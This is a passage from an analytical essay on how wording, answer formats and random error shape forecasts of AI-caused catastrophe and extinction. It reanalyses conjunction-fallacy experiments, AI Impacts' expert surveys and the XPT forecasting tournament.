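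The wording of such questions still greatly affects how often people make this error. Among students who estimated what percentage of surveyed men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that using frequencies like these can reduce and even eliminate many errors of judgment. His colleague Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about whether people would still make the error when questions used frequencies, and they agreed to run a joint test with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

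Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, used Linda, a character from the best-known of the earlier experiments. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. In the original version, 85% of 142 students thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The 2001 study asked each group of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted just one of the descriptions below. Kahneman expected the error to remain with the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", but Hertwig expected it to disappear, since "and are" is hard to read as joining two separate groups.

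| Description | With one unrelated description | Alone | With five others, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not asked |

Each prediction held in some conditions. When students judged a single description, the error appeared with "and" but not with the clearer phrases, as Hertwig had predicted. When they also judged other descriptions, such as high school teachers, it appeared even with the clearer phrases. For a second character, James, the error did not appear with any wording in the first experiment, but the other two experiments showed the same pattern as for Linda.

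Hertwig pointed out that adding descriptions had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but hardly changed the estimate for "and are", so the choice of neighbouring items can create or remove the error. Kahneman thought that comparing several items encourages people to judge by resemblance, while a single item leaves them time to notice what the words imply. Both accepted that comparison matters. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of the students gave estimates for the two items that summed to 100, although nobody had told them to, and the error was more common among these students.

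Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The entry in FORRT's replication catalogue, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the outcome as mixed: the error appeared for Linda but not for James, and the ambiguity of "and" did not explain it. The word is ambiguous, but removing the ambiguity evidently does not eliminate the error. This is a problem for surveys about catastrophe, which usually ask each question alongside others and so encourage comparison.

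### How naming causes and offering boxes change an estimate

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in 1994, called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. If s stands for the strength of that evidence, or support, the judged probability of A rather than B is

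s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

Spelling out the ways an event could happen tends to make people judge it more likely, because it reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%.

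Suppose a respondent gives "AI causes human extinction" a support of 1 and the alternative a support of 19. The judged probability is 1 ÷ 20 = 5%. If the question instead lists misuse, loss of control and other routes, with supports of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, the total support is 2 and the answer rises to 2 ÷ 21 = 9.5%. In support theory, a general description can't have more support than its parts combined, but it can have less than one part alone. A vivid account of people losing control, for example, might have a support of 1.5. With the alternative still at 19, the respondent would answer 7.3% for extinction through loss of control and 5% for extinction from AI in general.

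Support theory predicts that separate estimates for several causes will tend to add up to more than a single estimate for all causes together. But in the XPT, the superforecasters' median for total extinction risk was about double the sum of their medians for the named causes. Unlisted dangers and the use of medians could explain this, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual examples can lower an estimate instead of raising it. A question that illustrated "human extinction" with nearby supernovas might therefore get lower answers than one with no examples.

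Another line of research looks at the number of answer boxes. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that when people divide 100% among several categories, their answers drift towards equal shares. They called this partition dependence, since the result depends on how the researcher has divided up the possibilities. A simple version of it is

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1 ÷ number of boxes)

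where w is the weight on equal shares. Take a respondent with a w of 10% who believes that extinction has a 1% chance. A yes-or-no question has two boxes, so the answer is 0.9% + 5% = 5.9%. If extinction is one of five boxes, as it might be on a severity scale like the one in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, the answer is 0.9% + 2% = 2.9%.

Splitting a box also raises the total probability given to its contents. If the same respondent believes that a catastrophe of any size has a 3% chance, and catastrophe is one of five boxes, the answer is 2.7% + 2% = 4.7%. If the researcher splits that box into extinction and catastrophes with survivors, making six boxes, the answers for those two add up to 2.7% + 3.3% = 6%.

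This drift can cause a violation when the two questions are in different formats. The respondent above would answer 5.9% for extinction as a yes-or-no question but 4.7% for any catastrophe as one box in five, although they believe a catastrophe is three times as likely as extinction. The drift can't cause a violation within one list of exclusive boxes, because adding a box to a total never reduces it. It also can't reverse the order of the answers to two yes-or-no questions, because it pulls both towards 50% by the same proportion.

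### How much random error can explain

People who answer the same question twice rarely give exactly the same number. In 2014 Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that many apparent biases come from this kind of noise in otherwise sound reasoning. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling instances and counting how many fit the event, but has a small chance, d, of miscounting each one. The average estimate is then

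(1 − 2d) × true value + d

With d at 5%, an event with a true probability of 1% gets an average answer of 5.9%, the same as in the yes-or-no example above. An event with a true probability of one in a million gets almost exactly 5%. Partition dependence and noise can therefore produce the same average answer to a single yes-or-no question. Changing the number of boxes would help tell them apart.

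Costello and Watts tested their model with combinations of answers in which the errors should cancel. By the rules of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is zero. If all four answers are too high by the same amount on average, the expression should still average zero, because two of the errors are added and two are subtracted. They found averages close to zero, even though many individual answers broke the rules of probability.

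For very small probabilities it is convenient to measure errors as ratios. Suppose a person's underlying beliefs are 1% for catastrophe and 0.5% for extinction, and that each answer has an independent error whose typical size is a factor of two. About two-thirds of catastrophe answers then fall between 0.5% and 2%. On a scale of natural logarithms:

1. The typical error in each answer is ln 2 = 0.693.
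2. The typical error in the difference between the two answers is √(0.693² + 0.693²) = 0.980.
3. The true gap is ln(1% ÷ 0.5%) = 0.693, which is 0.707 times the typical error in the difference.
4. If the errors follow a bell curve, they exceed the gap in the wrong direction about 24% of the time.

So about 24% of people with these beliefs would rate extinction as more probable than catastrophe, even though none of them believes it is. If the true gap were tenfold, it would be 2.303 ÷ 0.980 = 2.35 times the typical error, and only about 1% would rate extinction higher. But the errors in the two answers may not be independent. Someone in a gloomy mood may exaggerate both, and the shared part of the error then cancels out when the answers are compared. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors.

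| True ratio of wider to narrower event | Inversions, independent errors | Inversions, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 34% | 18% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1% | Under 0.001% |

In the XPT, the median AI expert thought that a catastrophe from AI by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction from AI. If people held exactly those beliefs but their answers had independent errors of a factor of two, they would rate extinction as likelier than catastrophe about 8% of the time. Such errors could therefore explain a few percent of experts in a tournament giving inverted answers, even if none of them had misunderstood anything.

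Errors of this size do not explain the experiments on professional forecasters and students. Errors that raise and lower answers equally on a ratio scale leave a group's median and geometric mean roughly unchanged, so neither should be higher for the part than for the whole. In the Istanbul experiment, the geometric mean for the part was 3.4 times that for the whole. Such errors also cannot lead more than half of a group to rate the part likelier than the whole, as 85% did in the Linda problem.

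Costello and Watts answered this second objection in 2017 by allowing more noise in judgments about combined events. In their model, people give an event with a true probability of 5% and a d of 5% an average rating of 9.5%. They give a combination with a true probability of 4% and a d of 10% an average rating of 13.2%, because the extra noise pushes the rating further towards 50%. This change lets the model meet the objection but makes the model harder to distinguish from a theory in which stories and causes bias people's judgment.

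Tversky and Kahneman had already rejected the idea that coherent beliefs lie beneath the errors. They attribute it to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who told them that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". Repeating a survey could partly answer this question for catastrophe forecasts. If 24% of people rate the part likelier than the whole because of fresh random errors each time, only about 6% should do so twice in a row. If the same people keep doing it, they either hold incoherent beliefs or consistently read the questions differently.

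### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect of format on estimates of extinction comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 912 college graduates, which accompanied the XPT. Respondents answering in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss coming up tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from a lightning strike, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then estimated the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1 in X".

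| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

In the second set of answers, AI is only a third as likely to end humanity this century as a particular newborn is to become US president. In both formats, the median for AI was still below the median for all causes, and AI's share of the total rose only from 40% to 50%, so someone who checked only for coherence would find nothing wrong with either set. But comparing the 2% for AI from the first set with the 1 in 15 million for all causes from the second would make the part look 300,000 times as likely as the whole.

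The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which lowered the answers. People may think of numbers between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage, and in hundreds of thousands when shown examples such as lightning strikes. A better experiment would have four groups, pairing each format (percentages or "1 in X") with examples of either common events, such as rolling a five, or rare ones. Each person would answer only once, so that having already taken the survey couldn't affect their answers.

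*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting risks, notes that readers of the "1 in X" format sometimes take a larger X to mean a larger risk, so that 1 in 700 looks more likely than 1 in 500. A few worried respondents may therefore have typed huge numbers to express great danger. This is unlikely to explain most of a 600,000-fold difference, but it could easily make a more severe outcome appear likelier than a less severe one. The review favours frequencies with a fixed denominator, and suggests that they may be easier to understand than percentages below 1%, which need decimals.

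In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in 2025, Katja Grace, lead author of the organization's survey of AI researchers, considers whether the respondents' 5% might really stand for a much smaller number. She thinks this unlikely, because someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would answer 5%. Many researchers also answered 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them had meant tiny numbers. Grace adds that people who had thought a great deal about the effects of advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who had not. If the "1 in X" answers were the considered ones, more thought should have led to much lower numbers.

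The argument about rounding is weaker than it looks. The college graduates' median was also 5% for extinction from any cause when they answered in percentages, and people from the same sample then gave tiny numbers in the other format. Many probably had no particular number in mind and chose one that felt low on the scale in front of them, rather than rounding a firm belief. The argument from people who had thought about AI is stronger, but people who already find AI dangerous may be more inclined to think about it, which would hide any drop in estimates caused by reflection.

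Grace also questions whether the "1 in X" answers are any more reliable than the percentages. The experiment shows that college graduates' answers depend heavily on how the question is asked, but not which answers are closer to the truth. The effect may be much smaller among AI researchers, who work with numbers, and smaller still among superforecasters. But even a thousandfold reduction would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI into about 1 in 260,000.

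AI Impacts knew of only one observation of the effect when it published its reply. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped to run the XPT, described the wider problem in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, saying "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The Forecasting Research Institute has since made this a research priority. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a discussion of its plans, mentions measuring how reliably people handle small probabilities and asking them to compare risks with one another. The Institute has also built tests of question framing into LEAP. Until a study varies the format and the examples separately, with experts as well as the public, it is safest to compare answers given in the same format.

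### Whether forecasters adjust to the scope of a question

Forecasters show what psychologists call scope insensitivity when they give much the same probability whatever the deadline. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting* describes a test of this. Kahneman had predicted that forecasters would largely ignore the deadline. During the Syrian civil war, Mellers asked one group of participants in a forecasting tournament to estimate the chance that President Bashar al-Assad's regime would fall within three months, and a separate group to estimate the chance that it would fall within six.

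| Forecasters | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | 6 months, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column assumes that the danger to the regime is the same in each three-month period. For superforecasters, the chance of surviving both periods is then 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of falling. Their answer of 24% is not far below that, and a forecaster might reasonably expect the danger to fade if the regime survived the first few months. The regular forecasters' answers are much harder to defend, because they imply that a regime with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months has only a 1 in 60 chance of falling in the next three if it survives.

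Superforecasters thus adjusted to the deadline without seeing the other version, which is harder than keeping two visible answers in order. But three and six months are familiar periods, and the probabilities were well within the range where forecasters get feedback. It is less clear that the skill carries over to a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2050 or 2100. If the annual risk were constant from the end of 2026, a 0.1% chance by the end of 2050 would become about 0.3% by the end of 2100. Answering 0.1% to both questions would be coherent, but it would imply almost no risk after 2050.

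## Surveys of AI researchers and the wording of the extinction question

AI researchers have answered nested questions about extinction in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Since 2022 respondents have answered a general question, on the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ...", and a loss-of-control question, which only replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third version, introduced in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the general question.

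In 2023 about half the respondents, chosen at random, got the general wording, and about a quarter got each of the others. Grace and colleagues give these results for the two years:

| Wording | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 |
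| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 |

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, and the interquartile range measures the spread of the middle half of the answers. Both are in percentage points.

The loss-of-control event and the 100-year event each lie inside the general one, but neither lies inside the other. People might lose control of AI and die out 300 years from now, or die out within 30 years because of AI they still controlled. The largest gap among the 2023 means, between 19.4% for loss of control and 14.4% for the 100-year wording, is therefore not incoherent. The relevant comparison is between loss of control and the general wording, where the gap is smaller.

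### Whether chance explains the gap

The published means and spreads are enough to test this. The uncertainty of a mean, its standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For the 2023 comparison:

1. The standard error is 23 ÷ √1,321 = 0.63 points for the general wording and 26 ÷ √661 = 1.01 points for loss of control.
2. The standard error of the difference is √(0.63² + 1.01²) = 1.19 points.
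3. The difference is 19.4 − 16.2 = 3.2 points, which is 2.7 standard errors. Statisticians call this ratio z.

If the two wordings really had the same average answer, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about 0.7% of the time.

| Comparison of means | Gap in points | Standard error | z | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control above general, 2023 | 3.2 | 1.19 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
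| Loss of control above general, 2022 | 4.8 | 2.74 | 1.8 | 8% |
| General above 100 years, 2023 | 1.8 | 1.07 | 1.7 | 9% |

The 2022 gap was larger but much less certain, because only 311 people answered the two questions. Weighting the two years' gaps by their precision gives a combined gap of 3.5 points and a z of 3.2, though some researchers may have taken part in both surveys. The 100-year gap is in the logically required direction, but it is too small to show that respondents adjusted for the deadline at all.

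The medians are less stable than the means. In 2023, 340 of the 661 respondents given the loss-of-control wording (51.4%) answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the mean would hardly have changed, but the median would have dropped below 10% and the well-known doubling would have disappeared.

Because respondents were assigned to wordings at random, each group's mean estimates what all the respondents would have answered to that wording. If every respondent would have given loss of control a probability no higher than that of the general event, its mean could be higher only by chance. So some researchers would very probably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both wordings separately. If everyone else gave equal answers to both, producing the 2023 gap would take 32% of researchers contradicting themselves by 10 points each, or 8% doing so by 40 points.

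Another round of survey answers would help. AI Impacts collected one in 2024, but its notice still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025 and June 2026.

### Why loss of control got the higher figure

When the inversion first appeared, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested that it might be noise, since different people had answered the two questions. It also suggested the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging something's probability by how closely it resembles a familiar picture. Noise was a reasonable guess in 2022 but is hard to defend after a second survey with more than six times as many answers to the two wordings.

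The second explanation fits the experiments on named causes, and support theory predicts the same result. The phrase "future AI advances" doesn't suggest how extinction would happen, while losing control of a powerful machine is a familiar story. Publicity about AI risk in 2023 can't fully explain the gap, which already existed in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

Some respondents may instead have taken the loss of control as given and estimated only what would follow. If they averaged 40% and everyone else averaged 16.2%, the same as for the general wording, they would need to be only 3.2 ÷ (40 − 16.2) = 13% of respondents to account for the whole 3.2-point gap. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which would probably have exposed a misreading shared by most of them but could easily have missed one shared by an eighth.

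"Causing" can be misread in another way. A respondent may think that if people fail to control an AI and die, the people are to blame rather than the "advance". For that respondent, the loss-of-control event is not part of the general one, so giving it a higher probability is not contradictory.

Rounding to 5% or 10% can exaggerate the gap between the medians, but people in both groups presumably round the same way, so there is no obvious reason rounding would raise one mean above the other.

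The spreads may indicate who answered differently. An interquartile range of 19 points would fit quartiles of 1% and 20%, and one of 29 points would fit 1% and 30%. If those were the quartiles, the wording made little difference to the most sceptical quarter of respondents, and the gap came from people who saw at least some risk. That could have happened because the wording made the scenario more vivid or because a minority read the question as conditional. The survey can't separate these explanations, but either is more plausible than researchers considering both events and judging the narrower one more likely than the broader one that includes it.

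### A larger gap in the question about "extremely bad" outcomes

Respondents also answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed that such machines will exist at some point and divided 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The 2023 figures, from 2,704 people, come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023):

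| Effect on humanity | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

"Extremely bad" has the same median as the general extinction wording. Grace and colleagues say this might suggest that respondents mostly took "extremely bad" to mean extinction or comparable disempowerment. The means don't support that, because in 2023 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes an average of 9% and extinction or disempowerment, which ought to be the narrower event, 16.2%.

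The assumption about high-level machine intelligence makes the mismatch worse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that such machines will ever exist and a 9% chance of an extremely bad effect if they do, which together contribute 8.1%. For the total to reach 16.2%, AI that never reached this level would need an 81% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment, and hardly anyone believes that weaker AI is nine times as dangerous.

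This 7.2-point gap has attracted much less attention than the one between the medians of 5% and 10%, but it is more than twice as large as the 3.2-point gap in means and too large to be due to chance. Answers between 0% and 100% that average 9% can have a standard deviation of at most 28.6 points, so the gap is at least six standard errors wide.

It also involves the same people, since almost everyone who finished the survey answered both kinds of question. No respondent can contribute more than 100 points to the gap, so at least 7% of those with the general wording must have given extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than extremely bad outcomes. If the first probability typically exceeded the second by 20 points in these answers, the share was at least 36%.

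An exact count would be easy because Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized answers online. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed only the timing questions from the 2023 data, explicitly leaving out those about AI's impact. The code is open, and AI Impacts invites anyone to run their own analyses with it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

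Not every clash would be a reasoning error. Some respondents may think that humans could permanently lose power without the result being extremely bad, and put that outcome in a milder box. Partition dependence may matter too, because an "extremely bad" outcome is one box in five, while the extinction question stands alone. A weight of 24% on equal shares and an underlying belief of 5.5% would reproduce both means:

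- Alone, with two possible outcomes: 0.76 × 5.5% + 0.24 × 50% = 16.2%
- As one box in five: 0.76 × 5.5% + 0.24 × 20% = 9.0%

The 2022 survey doesn't fit this explanation well. It used the same formats, yet the means were only 1.7 points apart, at 15.7% and 14%. The 2022 samples were small enough that chance may have hidden part of the gap. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, so what respondents read beforehand may have lowered one answer or raised the other. The many people who answered 0% or 1% also can't have been strongly drawn towards equal shares.

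Wording has also mattered outside ESPAI. AI Impacts notes that a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, with a similar but not identical question about extremely bad outcomes, had a median answer of 2%.

### Probabilities that fall as the deadline lengthens

Half the respondents gave the probability that AI will reach various milestones within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 in one case). These probabilities can't fall as the period gets longer. The other half gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached.

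In 2023, Grace and colleagues found 196 people who gave lower probabilities for later deadlines than for earlier ones. They treated these answers as errors and removed them. They also checked whether any of the same people had made a related mistake, giving probabilities for the three deadlines that added up to 100%. They found seven who had, and removed those answers too.

The second rule detects a mistake that a check for order would miss. A respondent who sees a 20% chance of the milestone in the first decade, 30% in the second and 50% after that should answer 20%, 50% and 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years. If they enter the chance for each separate period instead, their answers of 20%, 30% and 50% still rise in order and look coherent. Someone who makes the same mistake but expects the milestone soon might answer 50%, 30% and 20%, which looks like a violation. Some of the 196 may therefore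 have had coherent beliefs but misunderstood the form.

The 196 respondents who made this error are 7% of all 2,778. If all of them belonged to the half that gave probabilities for fixed years, they are about 14% of that half. The paper's description of the cleaning covers both formats, so the true rate among people who could make the error lies between these figures. Each respondent gave between five and ten sets of three answers, estimating dates for four tasks and then for either high-level machine intelligence alone or a series of occupations. If each of the 196 made the error only once, about 1% of all the sets were out of order.

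That is a low rate, as one would expect when the deadlines appear side by side. Researchers did much worse when a logical connection was spread over two questions that different people answered. One group estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and another when machines will be able to do every occupation. If an occupation is made up of tasks, the first achievement brings the second with it. The second should then be at least as likely by any date. Adamczewski gives the answers of respondents who worked with fixed years:

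| Time from 2023 | Every task, mean | Every occupation, mean | Every task, median | Every occupation, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% | 10% | 0% |
| Within 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% | 30% | 2% |

The narrower event got about three times the average probability of the wider one. This inversion is much larger than the one in the extinction questions, and it has appeared in every round of the survey since 2016. Differences in the wording and order of the questions partly excuse it. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. By then they had spent several minutes thinking about what could prevent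 automation, whereas the loss-of-control wording probably reminded people of a way that disaster could happen.

Even asking for years instead of probabilities makes a large difference. For the every-task milestone, the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% chance after 34 years, while the answers of people who gave years for fixed probabilities implied 17 years. Adamczewski accepts that purists might describe expert opinion on these questions as "undefined or unstable", but argues that a combined estimate is still more useful than leaving readers to pick the version they prefer.

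### How much of the 5% is extinction

In January 2024, news headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey doesn't support that claim, because respondents gave a single number for extinction and disempowerment together. Someone who answered 5% might have meant 5% for extinction and nothing for disempowerment, or the reverse. If they meant a 5% chance of AI takeover and accepted Redwood Research's estimate that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, their figure for extinction alone would be 1.25%.

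AI Impacts acknowledges in its October 2025 reply to critics that it doesn't know how much probability respondents assign to literal extinction, because its question combines extinction with disempowerment. The survey team chose the broader wording because they were interested in any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies. They see some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low. Several people mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and in conversation AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction. AI Impacts adds that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. So a respondent's answer to the combined question may not equal the sum of the probabilities they would give for each outcome separately.

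This concession is more serious than anything the survey's best-known critics asked for. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers criticized the questions and who answered them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He objected that some questions made respondents assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, so almost any answer could be used to support an alarming conclusion. The question about extremely bad outcomes includes that assumption, but the three wordings of the extinction question do not. The average answer was also lower with the assumption than without it, the opposite of what one would expect if the assumption had inflated the results.

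Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He thought the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. This is a fair description of the general wording. But the loss-of-control wording comes closest to specifying a mechanism, and respondents gave it higher probabilities. A more specific question might be better for other reasons, but it would not necessarily produce lower estimates.

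Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation and suspected that busy senior people generally do. She was partly right, since researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But AI Impacts found that those who did respond held similar views to respondents overall, with 59.0% giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. The share was 48.0% among respondents with at least 20 years in their field.

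The October 2025 reply mostly addresses this last kind of criticism. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered anything reached the final page. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the 5% who dropped out and the 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried of all. The medians would also be 5% if the survey had included only people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI. These checks make it hard to argue that a few committed worriers produced the result, though they can't show what the 85% of invited researchers who never responded believe.

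The reply is less convincing about wording. AI Impacts points out that all four questions had medians of 5% or 10%, and treats this as a sign that the finding is robust. Part of the argument uses the nesting rule. If some respondents give at least 5% to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and others give at least 5% to a more specific version of the danger, then the group as a whole should give at least 5% to the general event. That reasoning is valid, but the median for loss of control was 10%, so the group should also give the general event at least 10%. The median among the 1,321 people who answered the question about the general event was 5%. "At least 5%" is an accurate summary of the medians only because none of the wordings produced a lower one.

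AI Impacts hardly disputes Dietterich's complaint that most respondents are not doing a careful risk analysis. Its own list of the survey's limitations begins with inconsistent and unreliable predictions. It defends the survey on the grounds that policy has to rest on somebody's guesses, and that these guesses at least refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### Surveys of people already concerned about AI

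ESPAI respondents have little room to explain what they meant by a number. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute let people explain their answers in a survey in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity does too little technical research on AI safety, and then because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

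Neither event contains the other. Researchers might solve the technical problems and a careless company might ignore the solution, which could push the second answer above the first. One respondent gave 20% and 90% for roughly this reason, believing that research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 10% and 5%, reasoning that an enormous research effort might also prevent disasters unrelated to AI disobedience. Without the respondents' comments, a reader might have taken one of these pairs for a mistake.

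The comments also show that one person's answer can change substantially with how they read a phrase, even when their beliefs stay the same. One respondent answered 56% to the second question but would have said 38% if they took it literally, because the people deploying an AI might want something terrible. Another answered 50%, which included futures in which nobody ever builds an AI capable enough to deliver what people want, but put the figure at about 15% on a narrower reading. Both had thought about the subject professionally.

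The word "disempowerment" caused the same difficulty in a February 2026 survey. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, participants estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 answers that the organisers could publish had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and ranged from 5% to 95%.

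This question resembles the ESPAI question but is broader in two ways and narrower in one. It covers any cause, including nuclear war. It also doesn't require disempowerment to be as severe as extinction, so a peaceful and permanent handover of power to machines might count. It is narrower because it has a deadline. Respondents interpreted the question in different ways. One excluded any future that human preferences still shape, even if no present-day humans remain. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. The median of 25% therefore combines estimates of different events. It also comes from people who mostly chose their careers because they consider the danger serious, so it can't be treated as a second expert opinion alongside the ESPAI median.

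Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 the general ESPAI question in its original wording. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at the talk that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median before the talk was already ten times that of the AI researchers.

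Most of that difference probably reflects who comes to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares also made two changes to the question, and mention both as possible reasons for the higher numbers. One was to tell respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. This makes the answer a conditional probability, and someone who expects governments to step in could coherently give a much higher figure than they would for the original question.

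The other change replaced the blank space for a number with seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range in their calculations. The seven midpoints average exactly 50%, so an audience that ticked boxes at random would have had nearly the same mean as this audience had before the talk. The answers were probably not random, since people who already knew the subject well mostly gave the same answer twice. But people who were unsure what to say would have tended to choose ranges near the middle of the list, far above the typical answer of an AI researcher. An ESPAI respondent who typed 5% would have had to tick the 5–20% range, which would have counted as 12.5% in the average.

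## Tournaments and expert panels that ask the same people about several levels

Most ESPAI respondents saw only one version of the extinction question, but participants in the XPT forecast both catastrophe and extinction and had months to think about how the two relate. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts wrote forecasts with reasons, then revised them in teams over four stages. Hadshar explains that the organisers rewarded good reasoning as well as accuracy. The last forecasts date from 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so they are no guide to current opinion.

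The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' medians for disasters from any cause by 2100 as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. The superforecasters' were about 9% and 1%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the implied share of catastrophes that end in extinction, and Hadshar's figures allow the same calculation for each cause:

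| Group and cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, any cause | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Superforecasters, engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
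| Superforecasters, natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

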